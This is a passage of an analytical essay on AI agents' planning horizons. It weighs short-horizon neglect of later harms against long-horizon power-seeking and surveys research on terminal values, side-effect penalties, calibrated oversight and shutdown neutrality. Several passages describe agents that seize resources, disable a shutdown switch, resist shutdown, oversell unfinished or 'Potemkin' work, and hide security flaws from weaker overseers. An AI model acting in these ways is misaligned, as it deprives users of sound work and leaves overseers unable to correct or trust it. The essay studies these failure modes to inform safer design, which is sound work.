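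In the model, dividing a 20-step job among four agents with 5 steps each removes any reason to take the servers. But there are now four deadlines, and during its last 4 steps each agent ignores a loss that is five steps away. Some agent would therefore neglect such a loss at 16 of the 20 steps, up from 4.

The division also works only if the agents stay separate. If they cooperated with their successors, as some people expect of the one-day traders, the chain could act as though it had a much longer horizon.

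### Punishment after the deadline

In the example so far, the agent takes the servers whenever they earn more than they cost. Carlsmith argues that such a choice also depends on how well the agent could do without breaking the rules, how much it dislikes the steps involved, how likely it is to succeed and how bad failure would be. An employee thinking of stealing from her company, for example, would weigh the money against her present job, her objection to lying and the risk of prison.

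The prospect of being caught may not deter an agent with a short horizon. Suppose the other team is certain to notice the missing servers at step 15, and the agent then loses 20 points. With the original numbers, an agent with a horizon of 13 or 14 steps still takes the servers, because the punishment comes too late to count. An agent with a horizon of 15 to 32 steps leaves them alone. An agent with a longer horizon takes them, because they bring in more points than it loses by taking them and being punished.

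A longer horizon can reduce power-seeking if punishment is reliable and comes before the agent has gained too much power. It wouldn't help against an agent that could use its new power to avoid the punishment.

### When a longer horizon cures neglect

The rule for switching on the monitor assumes that the crash lowers the agent's reward once it is within the agent's horizon, but with many rewards it would not. For example, if the agent earns points only for clearing requests on its own service, and the crash affects a different service, the agent loses no points however far ahead it looks.

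| | Horizon of 3 steps | Horizon of 8 steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward counts the crash** | Leaves the monitor off | Switches the monitor on |
| **Reward does not count the crash** | Leaves the monitor off | Leaves the monitor off |

With a horizon of 8 steps and a reward that leaves out the crash, the agent does not neglect the crash in the strict sense, because it gives the crash no weight due to the reward rather than the deadline. The people who depend on the service are no better off for that. If the designer then lengthens the horizon to 20 steps, the agent also takes the servers, so the longer horizon adds the danger of power-seeking without any benefit.

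A longer horizon can strengthen or weaken a recommendation system's incentive to change what its users want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) found that a longer horizon can make more kinds of influence possible and give influence more time to increase the system's reward, but can also expose the later drawbacks of that influence.

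Clickbait attracts more clicks now but makes users trust the recommendations less, so they click less later. A system that optimizes only for the next click always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A longer horizon helps here because the loss of trust eventually reduces the system's own reward.

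In another of their examples, a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob dislikes the first conspiracy video, which loses the system 100 points, but the video changes his tastes, and each later one gains the system 100. The system breaks even after two steps and has a net gain from the third onward. Bob's original wish to avoid such videos no longer affects the reward, so a longer horizon only increases the total reward from influencing him.

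Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive for unwanted influence. They also prove that, in a simple class of problems with two possible sets of preferences, a long enough horizon always creates such an incentive if the changed preferences bring a higher average reward.

Current training may often leave out later losses. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that common methods of making models helpful and harmless generally judge single outputs and miss harm that is delayed or builds up over many conversations. It recommends that developers state whose welfare they are optimizing and over what period. They need to state both, because changing the period doesn't help people whose welfare the reward leaves out.

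Economists have debated a similar question about rulers. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, compares roving bandits, who steal and move on, with a stationary bandit, who stays and collects taxes. The stationary bandit takes a share of what the country produces, so he has a reason to keep it productive. But if a ruler expects to lose power soon, he gains by seizing any property worth more than the taxes he would collect from it in the time he has left. If an orchard is worth 100 and yields 8 a year in taxes, a ruler who expects to last ten years would collect only 80, so he seizes it.

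*Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that rulers such as Stalin and Mao may have wanted personal power more than revenue. It adds that a ruler who expects to stay has more at stake, and so may try harder to control the population and resist reforms that could make people rich and free enough to overthrow him. A long horizon gives such a ruler reason both to look after the country and to hold on to power. The parallel with AI agents is loose, because designers can change an agent's rewards.

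### Comparing the two dangers

Neglect is probably the more common danger at present. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AIs that oversell their work, fail to mention problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. These faults occur mostly on large tasks and on tasks that a program cannot easily check. They resemble neglect, though some may be due to limited skill.

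Forbidden shortcuts that give an agent more resources or control seem rarer. The agents that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested took them in about one run in twenty, and three of the seven tasks accounted for 84.9% of the cases. Unauthorized changes in SABench were about three times as common as these shortcuts. However, the two tests used different tasks and models, and neither isolates this danger.

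The rate for shortcuts may even overstate the tendency to gather power, because in many cases the agent had no other way to finish the task. *SysAdmin* (2026) proposes a stricter measure for agents that administer computer systems. It defines the minimum resources and permissions a task requires and measures how much more the agent acquires. An agent that took only what it needed would not score as power-seeking on this measure, even if it broke a rule.

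Power-seeking could do more harm in a single case and may be harder to reverse. Carlsmith compares it with a nuclear accident. Contamination is difficult to clean up, but a capable agent that wants to keep its power would actively try to spread and to stop people from containing it. Power is easier to recover from a short-horizon agent because, he notes, such an agent is more likely to give it up after using it.

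A short horizon also limits how much power is worth having. Carlsmith points out that an agent with a limited task can often get more than 99% of what it wants without destructive power-seeking, whereas an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible across all time and space can always use more power. This is less reassuring as episodes get longer.

Short-sighted misconduct is often easier to notice than misconduct that serves long-term goals. Redwood Research argues that an AI that cares only about its current task has to act now and has little reason to worry about being discovered later. An AI with long-term goals can behave well until people trust it with more power. But if developers just penalize the misconduct they notice, they may select for AIs that hide it better or wait longer, which could turn the short-sighted problem into the long-term one.

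People can also easily notice small harms one at a time but struggle to recognize the overall damage. *What failure looks like* describes a future in which AI systems pursue whatever people can measure over short periods, such as profit or the number of reported crimes. The aims behind these measures gradually suffer, but people get richer for a while, so there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. A sudden seizure of power would be far more obvious, but people might notice it only when they could no longer recover.

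### A deferred risk of catastrophic scale

The harm from neglect depends on the work the agent is doing, so neglect is not necessarily the smaller danger, even though a crashed web service is minor compared with a loss of human control.

Suppose developers ask an agent to find out by Friday whether a powerful new AI is safe to release. A thorough investigation would take a month. The agent runs the tests whose results its developers can check, then reports that the new AI is safe without mentioning its doubts. The report gets a high score on Friday. A year later, the new AI takes control of critical systems and people cannot get them back.

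The agent that wrote the report neither wanted nor gained power. It still helped cause the kind of disaster that its short horizon was supposed to prevent, because another system sought power. If the careless report raises the probability of such a disaster by one in a thousand, it does as much expected harm as an agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking control itself, so neglect is not always the smaller danger.

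Redwood Research calls this kind of output "Potemkin work", after the fake villages of Russian legend, and considers it the main near-term risk from fitness-seekers. Researchers can test whether AI has become more capable relatively easily, by running an experiment and seeing whether performance improves. Safety research is harder to check, so careless AI work could speed up capabilities research much more than safety research and leave developers with false confidence.

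*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) explains part of the difficulty. Researchers cannot safely put an advanced AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. They have to study substitutes, such as whether it is honest, and judge how much these reveal. People make systematic errors when judging such work, so a rater may reward a convincing but wrong report.

A short horizon is only one possible cause of a bad safety report. The agent may lack the skill to do better, or its raters may be unable to recognize good work however long they wait. Lengthening the horizon would help only if people discovered the later failure and it affected the agent's reward, as in the top row of the two-by-two table. It would not help if the failure were a disaster that left people unable to adjust the reward.

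Redwood Research notes that careless AI work could even help, by giving people more time, if safety depends mainly on people doing the research themselves while AI development slows down. In the same essay, which is openly speculative, Redwood also expects the balance between the two dangers to shift. AIs far more capable than people might seize control even for a short-term goal, if force were the most reliable way to achieve it. In the two-threshold model, this corresponds to a large *g*, which makes power worth having at almost any horizon.

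Neglect could also cause a catastrophe without any single large mistake. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a sudden, decisive catastrophe with one in which smaller harms accumulate until they pass a critical threshold. Forgotten temporary passwords could add up in this way if enough of them remained in the systems that run a country's power grid or banks.

Such passwords also make power easier to gain. Suppose earlier agents have left so many in place that an agent loses 4 points instead of 12 by taking the servers. If the other numbers stay the same, any agent with a horizon longer than 4 steps takes the servers, and any agent with a shorter one leaves the monitor off. The earlier agents' neglect has removed the range of horizons in which later agents were safe.

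## Ways to make the period after the deadline count

If neglect by earlier agents can make later agents more dangerous, designers have good reason to make each agent consider what its actions will cause after its deadline. This is hard to do without also giving the agent the long horizon that makes power worth having.

### Terminal values

A terminal value is a number assigned to the state at the deadline to represent the value of everything that happens afterward. The agent still stops acting at the deadline, but its return now depends on the state it leaves behind.

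Pardo and colleagues have the agent learn this value from experience. Their partial-episode bootstrapping adds it to the return whenever the time limit cuts an episode short:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G + \gamma^{k}\, V(s_{\text{end}})\,\right]$$

Here *V*(*s*) is the agent's expected return from state *s* under its current policy, *G* is the time-limited return, *k* is the number of steps until the cut-off, and *s*_end is the state at that point. If the episode ends for a reason other than the time limit, such as a robot falling over, the method adds nothing.

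This solves the Last Moment problem. With γ = 0.99, being stuck in state B forever is worth −100. An agent that jumps at the last step gains 1 but ends up in B, which is worth −99 after one step of discounting. The jump is therefore worth −98, the same as it would be without a deadline.

The method also worked for Hopper, the robot that had learned to dive at the end of an episode. After training on 200-step episodes, it could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, the agent controlled a ball that pushed a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target. In 1,000-step tests, the agent reached far more targets than an agent trained without the added estimate.

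The estimate covers only consequences that the agent has had a chance to learn about. Suppose every training episode for the web-service agent lasts an hour and starts with a healthy service. A leak that takes ten hours to cause a crash never causes one in training, so the agent can't learn that leaving the monitor off leads to a crash. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states. If some episodes start nine hours into the leak, the agent sees the crash and learns that the states just before it are bad. From episodes that start earlier in the leak, it can then work back, hour by hour, to switching the monitor off.

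A learned terminal value also gives the agent a reason to seek power again, because it includes everything the agent could earn later. In the two-threshold example, the agent loses 12 points by taking another team's servers and then earns 1 point per step from them, so with five steps left it doesn't take them. If the agent also counts rewards after the deadline, the servers are worth about 100 points at γ = 0.99, so it takes them.

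Designers can avoid this by writing the terminal value themselves and including only harms. For example, they could subtract 10 points if the monitor is off at the deadline. The agent would then give up 1 point to switch it on, and would still have no reason to take the servers. But this works only for harms the designers thought of.

### Scoring what is left of a business

Business simulations show how much a hand-written terminal value can leave out. Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Business Arena*, had language-model agents run an international trading shop for 30 simulated days, starting with $80,000. The final score depends on

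$$\text{final assets} = \text{cash} + 0.97\,(\text{escrow} + \text{receivables}) + 0.85\,\text{inventory} - \text{payables} - \text{loans}$$

Escrow is money held back until an order is complete, receivables are what customers owe the shop, and payables are what the shop owes its suppliers. The formula subtracts all of the shop's debts, which prevents a simple kind of offloading. An agent can't raise its score by borrowing $10,000 on the last day or by leaving a supplier unpaid.

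Unsold stock counts at 85% of its cost. Buying $1,000 of goods on the last day therefore lowers the score by $150, which discourages the agent from leaving a full warehouse. But $1,000 of goods that nobody wants count as much as $1,000 of goods that would sell the next morning. The score also leaves out the shop's reputation, so an agent that ignores customers' questions on the last day loses only the sales it would have made that day.

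*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) has eight companies compete in one market for 500 simulated days. Each company's score is its final cash plus the liquidation value of its stock, minus what it started with. The score excludes production capacity, product knowledge, goodwill and unfinished projects. Knowledge loses only about a fifth of its value over 500 days, so a successor would still benefit from most of it. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the time limit "creates a genuine incentive to avoid late investments" that would pay off after the simulation ends.

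In a middling run by GPT-6 Astra, the agent stopped reordering on day 490. Over the last ten days it took in $39,775 and ended with 53 units in stock. This made sense under the score, since leftover stock was worth only about 31% of its purchase cost. A successor would have taken over plenty of cash but a nearly empty warehouse, and would have had to wait five to ten days for new deliveries.

To see how much the value of leftover stock mattered, Yan and colleagues recalculated all 216 results from the main experiment using cash alone. All nine competitors, including one that followed fixed rules, kept their ranks. Astra's average score fell only from $116,940 to $115,850, because it had little stock left. The recalculation used the decisions the agents had already made, so it doesn't show how they would have behaved if they had known that only cash would count.

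Another simulation did score agents on cash alone. In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), agents ran a software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. Only three models finished any run with more than that, and two of them had no customers left at the end of their best run. GPT-5.6 Sol ended with $11.3 million but had lost all its customers by day 420. Claude Opus 4.8 ended with $2.4 million and had lost its customers even earlier.

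A successor would have inherited money but no business. The deadline can't fully explain this, since a company with no customers also loses income before day 500. Claude Fable 5 kept some customers into the final week and earned the most, $12.6 million. Even so, on day 469 it forecast that its weekly operating spending would fall from $35,000 to $7,000 by the last week.

All three scores reward agents for ending with more money, which is useful for almost any goal. An agent scored on its final wealth has a reason to gather resources until the last step, even if it will never use them. A terminal value that penalizes damage is therefore safer than one that rewards assets.

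### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Instead of listing harms one by one, designers can consider what someone might want to do next. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, propose rewarding an agent for leaving the world in a state from which it could still do other tasks. A broken vase matters because nobody can put flowers in it later. In each state, the agent receives this bonus on top of its ordinary reward:

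$$\text{bonus} = \beta\, D \sum_i F_i\, V_i, \qquad V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i}\right]$$

Each future task *i* is to reach a particular goal state, and *N*ᵢ is the number of steps the best plan would take to get there from the current state. The value *V*ᵢ is 1 if the world is already in the goal state, shrinks with each step needed to reach it, and is 0 if it can't be reached. *F*ᵢ is the probability that someone will want task *i* done. Krakovna and colleagues make all goals equally likely.

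The factor *D* is 1 after the current task ends and 1 − γ before then, as though each step had a 1 − γ chance of being the last. The weight β sets how much future tasks count, and Krakovna and colleagues choose the highest value at which the agent still completes its current task.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and there are two equally likely future tasks: putting flowers in the vase, which takes three steps, and closing a window, which takes two. If the vase is intact when the current task ends, the sum is (0.729 + 0.81)/2, or about 0.77. If the vase is broken, the first term is zero and the sum is about 0.41. Breaking the vase reduces the agent's reward by about 0.36β, so the agent will walk around it if the detour reduces the reward by less than that.

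An older approach rewards only reversibility, the ability to return to the starting state. This fails when the task requires an irreversible change. An agent that makes an omelette has to break eggs, so it loses the whole reversibility reward and would lose no more by setting the kitchen on fire. A fire reduces the future-task reward much more than broken eggs do because it rules out many more tasks.

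Krakovna and colleagues compared the two rewards in small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to push a box out of its way and could not return to the starting state whichever way it pushed. With the reversibility reward, the agent took the quickest route and pushed the box into a corner, where it was permanently stuck. With the future-task reward, the agent took a slightly longer route that left the box movable.

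The exact calculation ran out of memory in the largest grid world, which had three boxes. In that world, a neural network that estimated the future-task values reduced the average number of side effects per episode from 3 to 1.04, so the method works less well when the agent has to approximate those values.

### When the agent protects too much

The future-task reward can also lead an agent to interfere with other people. In another grid world, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a person who will eat it. Once the sushi is eaten, future tasks that involve it will be impossible, so the agent takes the plate off the belt.

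The incentive to interfere is hard to avoid with this reward. Krakovna and colleagues consider a world that will change permanently from one state to another unless the agent prevents it. They show that the agent will prevent the change unless tasks that need the first state are much less likely than tasks that need the second. At γ = 0.99, tasks of the first kind would have to be no more than 1% as likely.

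To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues compare the actual world with a baseline, the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start. Let *n* be the number of steps a future task would take from the actual state and *n*′ the number from the baseline state. In a deterministic world, where chance plays no part, the value of the task becomes

$$V_i = \gamma^{\max(n,\, n')}$$

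The agent now gets credit only for the slower of the two. If the person would have eaten the sushi anyway, *n*′ is infinite, and the agent gains nothing by saving it. In any deterministic world, no plan can earn more of this reward than doing nothing, because the larger of *n* and *n*′ is never smaller than *n*′. With the baseline, the agent in the sushi test left the plate alone.

The proof does not cover chance events. Suppose a visitor has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not restrain the visitor in the cases where the visitor would knock it over, and it should not break the vase itself in the other 90%. Judging the agent's actions requires knowing what the visitor would have done in that particular case. A simulator can replay the same random events without the agent, but Krakovna and colleagues do not know how to do this in the real world.

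The version without a baseline encourages power-seeking almost by definition. It rewards the agent for how well it could pursue many different goals, which is very close to how Turner and colleagues define power. Taking another team's servers would let the agent do more future tasks more quickly, while being shut down would prevent it from doing any.

With the baseline, the agent earns nothing for gaining extra abilities, because it gets no credit for doing a task faster than it could have by default. But it still loses reward if it ends up with fewer abilities than it would have had by doing nothing, so it could have a reason to resist if people decided to shut it down because of something it did.

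The reward also misses some deferred risks, because it is calculated as if whoever does the future task will follow the best plan from the start. If the web-service agent leaves the monitor off, switching it back on takes one command, so at γ = 0.99 the reward for a task that needs the monitor falls by only about 1%. But the engineer on duty may not know that the monitor is off, and the service could crash before anyone switches it back on.

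### The dropped vase and the open door

Whether a penalty catches a delayed effect depends on its baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) considers a stepwise baseline, which compares the current state with the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. Just after the drop, the vase is still whole, so there is no damage to penalize. By the time it hits the ground, the agent's latest action is something else, and skipping that action would not have saved the vase, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

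To fix this, the penalty can use rollouts, which are predictions of what would happen if the agent did nothing more. Just after the drop, the vase breaks in the rollout from the actual state but not in the rollout from the baseline, so the penalty applies immediately. A penalty that compares the rollouts only ten steps later misses the damage if the vase takes twelve steps to fall. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the rollouts at every later step, with discounting.

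Rollouts still leave a gap, which the 2020 paper illustrates with an agent that has to go to a store. The agent opens the front door to leave. If it doesn't close the door behind it, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With the stepwise baseline, the events go like this:

1. The agent opens the door. The rollout predicts a broken vase, so the agent pays the penalty immediately.
2. The broken vase is now what will happen if the agent does nothing, so leaving the door open costs nothing more.
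3. Closing the door would save the vase but would not refund the penalty, so the agent walks on and the vase breaks.

If the baseline is instead the world in which the agent never left the house, the vase is intact in the baseline, so the agent loses reward if the vase breaks and has a reason to close the door. The same applies to a web-service agent that has to switch off the monitor during a repair. A penalty only for switching the monitor off gives the agent no reason to switch it back on.

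Comparing with the start can cause the opposite problem, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. Suppose an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. In the baseline the vase falls off the belt and breaks, so the rescue counts as a deviation. After collecting the reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt. Designers can prevent this by rewarding the agent for every step at which the vase is intact, instead of for the rescue.

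The choice of measure also affects power-seeking. Relative reachability, the measure proposed in the 2018 paper, penalizes an agent only for making states harder to reach. Attainable utility, a related measure developed by Turner and colleagues, penalizes both gains and losses in the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. If taking the servers raised the agent's ability to pursue one of those goals from 0.6 to 0.8, only attainable utility would penalize the increase.

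### Conservatism that rises after harm

All these penalties need a weight. If it is too low the agent does damage, and if it is too high the agent does nothing useful. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight according to how much harm actually occurs. Several overseers, which can be weaker AI models, score each possible action *a*. The penalty measures how far those scores differ from the scores for a cautious default action *a*₀:

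$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \left|\,q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\,\right|$$

The system picks the action with the highest value of *U* − λΔ, where *U* is the agent's own score for the action and λ is the weight. It then observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here α is the rate of harm the designers will tolerate and η sets the size of each adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless actions cancel one harmful action.

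Later costs can count here even if the harm takes time to appear. If every loss comes to light within *D* rounds, Overman and Bayati prove that

$$\text{average loss} \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + D + 1}{t+1}$$

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the system always choose the default. A delay of 100 rounds can add about 0.1 to the limit after 1,000 decisions, but only 0.01 after 10,000. The crash at three in the morning would make the system more careful the next day, though it wouldn't help the people who had lost their service.

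Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 software repairs. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three versions of each repair. In about half the cases, it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough version. Ten weaker models reviewed each version alongside four randomly chosen files from the project.

| How the system chose a version | Chosen version had a hidden flaw | Chosen version solved the problem |
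|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Calibrated, α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Calibrated, α = 0.20 | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

Hidden flaws are a good example of deferred risk, and the method kept their frequency close to the chosen rate. But at α = 0.05 the system solved only about half as many problems as it did without the penalty. The researchers also knew which versions had flaws and told the system immediately after each choice, whereas a company might learn of a flaw only after a break-in, or never.

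The method controls an average, so Overman and Bayati consider it poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. It also assumes the default action is harmless, but doing nothing while a service is down does harm.

The method leaves the agent's own score *U* unchanged, so it does not give the agent a longer horizon. The penalty also discourages taking the servers if the overseers notice that doing so is unusual. However, an agent that already cared about its future choices could gain by hiding its losses, because the weight falls when the system observes no harm.

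### What an overseer can foresee

MONA's overseer judges later harms before they occur, so the method catches only the harms the overseer foresees. An engineer who sees the command that switches off the monitor will object if they know the memory is leaking, but otherwise they may accept the command as a temporary measure.

Overman and Bayati's method also relies on the overseers' judgment, and their analysis shows the effect of poor foresight. Let *B* be the most the agent can gain, by its own score, from departing from the default, and let κ be the smallest penalty Δ for any harmful action. A weight of *B*/κ on the penalty is then enough to prevent all harm. If *B* is 1 and κ is 0.5, a weight of 2 is enough. If the overseers barely distinguish a harmful action from the default, so that κ is only 0.01, the weight may have to be 100. At that weight, the system would also reject many harmless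 actions that seemed slightly unusual to the overseers.

Overseers can improve by comparing their predictions with what happened later. This need not lengthen the agent's horizon, as long as developers use the comparison to train the overseer and don't change the reward the agent has already received. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer, perhaps most easily about consequences that are far off and hard to check.

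### Saved states, approvals and handovers

Companies can also reduce harm after the deadline without changing the agent's goals. The following measures don't give the agent a new reason to seek power, but each has limits.

A saved state in Business Arena includes the agent's conversation, its files and the whole simulated market, so researchers can return to exactly the same position and try different decisions. They could also measure neglect by loading the last day's state and having a second agent run the shop for another month. The second agent's profit would show what the first had left behind, so researchers wouldn't need a formula to estimate the value of unsold stock.

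Pan and colleagues point out that people cannot undo losses in a live business. A company can restore its files, but not the trust of a customer who received a false answer. It may also discover a problem too late to restore a clean copy. If it keeps nightly copies for 30 days and an intruder uses a forgotten temporary password 45 days after an agent created it, every remaining copy contains that password.

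Requiring approval before irreversible actions guards against damage that restoring a saved state cannot repair. This depends on recognizing which actions are irreversible, and Waghmare and Sufi's ratings show how hard that is. It also doesn't address small, reversible changes that become harmful because nobody notices them.

Waiting for approval can make an agent near its deadline fail the task, for example if approval takes twenty minutes and the agent has ten left. In PropensityBench, agents under pressure often turned to a forbidden tool when the permitted one didn't work. An approval rule is therefore more reliable if the system blocks the action until a person agrees than if the agent only has instructions to ask.

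A handover rule makes a clean final state part of the task. For example, the web-service agent might get no points unless the monitor is on, all temporary passwords are gone and the earlier tests still pass. In the example with ten queued requests, where the agent previously cleared all ten and left the monitor off, it would now get 9 points for switching the monitor on and 0 for leaving it off. SWE-Maintain's results support the test requirement, since agents had no clear disadvantage on their own earlier code when that code passed the tests.

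A rule like this works only as well as the check behind it. An agent could turn the monitor on but set it to alert only when memory is completely full. It could also write a reassuring handover note, so the check has to examine the system itself. A clean final state also can't undo harm that has already spread, such as from an email with false information the agent sent an hour earlier.

Handover rules can also make an agent give back power. Suppose the agent must return any borrowed servers before the deadline, which takes one step. With *k* steps left, an agent that takes the servers now can clear 2(*k* − 4) requests instead of *k*. It gains only if more than eight steps remain, compared with six without the rule. The rule reduces the incentive to take servers but doesn't remove it, and leaves fewer resources for a later agent to misuse.

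### Neutrality about shutdown

Another approach keeps the agent's concern for the future and tries to remove only its reason to resist shutdown. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed agents that compare outcomes only between runs of the same length. Such an agent can prefer a good ten-step run to a bad one, but it has no preference between a ten-step run and a five-step run.

To act under uncertainty, the agent also has to be neutral. It works out how well each action would do at each possible run length, then combines the results using fixed weights. An ordinary agent would weight them by the actual probabilities of those lengths, which its actions can change.

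Suppose the web-service agent earns 1 point per step and has ten steps left, with a 50% chance that the engineer will shut it down after five. It can spend one step disabling the shutdown switch, which reduces that chance to 10% rather than zero because the engineer could still cut the power.

| | Points if the run lasts 5 steps | Points if it lasts 10 steps | Average using the actual probabilities |
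|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Disable the switch | 4 | 9 | 8.5 |

An ordinary agent disables the switch because this raises its average from 7.5 to 8.5. A neutral agent leaves the switch alone, whatever fixed weights it uses, because disabling the switch loses a point at either length.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train such agents. The agent repeatedly plays in a small grid world where it can collect coins and choose whether to delay its shutdown. It earns less for a run if it has often chosen that run's length before. Its best policy is therefore to vary the length at random and collect as many coins as it can each time. Simple agents learned to do this.

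Neutrality removes the agent's reason to seek more time, but not its reason to gather resources. Taking the other team's servers loses the agent 1 point in a five-step run and gains it 4 in a ten-step run, so an agent that gives the two lengths equal weight takes the servers. Neutrality also does not make the agent care about a crash after shutdown. Designers would still need something like a terminal value for that.

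The two could work well together. Because a neutral agent gives weight to the possibility of a five-step run, a penalty for leaving the monitor off would matter at step five as well as at step ten. The agent would have a reason to keep the service in a safe condition throughout, in case someone stopped the run early.

One published criticism is that gaps in an agent's preferences may not last. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell treat an agent with such gaps as a committee whose members must all agree before it acts. Suppose one member cares about short runs and the other about long runs. Some choices would cost the first member 1 point and gain the second 3, and others would do the reverse. Each member would veto the choices that hurt it, but both would do better on average if they agreed in advance to accept both kinds. Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents therefore tend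 to fill the gaps in their preferences. If an agent filled them by ranking long runs above short ones, it would again have a reason to resist shutdown.

The objection is weaker against a neutral agent, since its fixed weights already let it accept such trades and give it no reason to give up anything for a longer run. But the weights have to stay fixed, because an agent that learned to adjust them to the actual probabilities would disable the switch.
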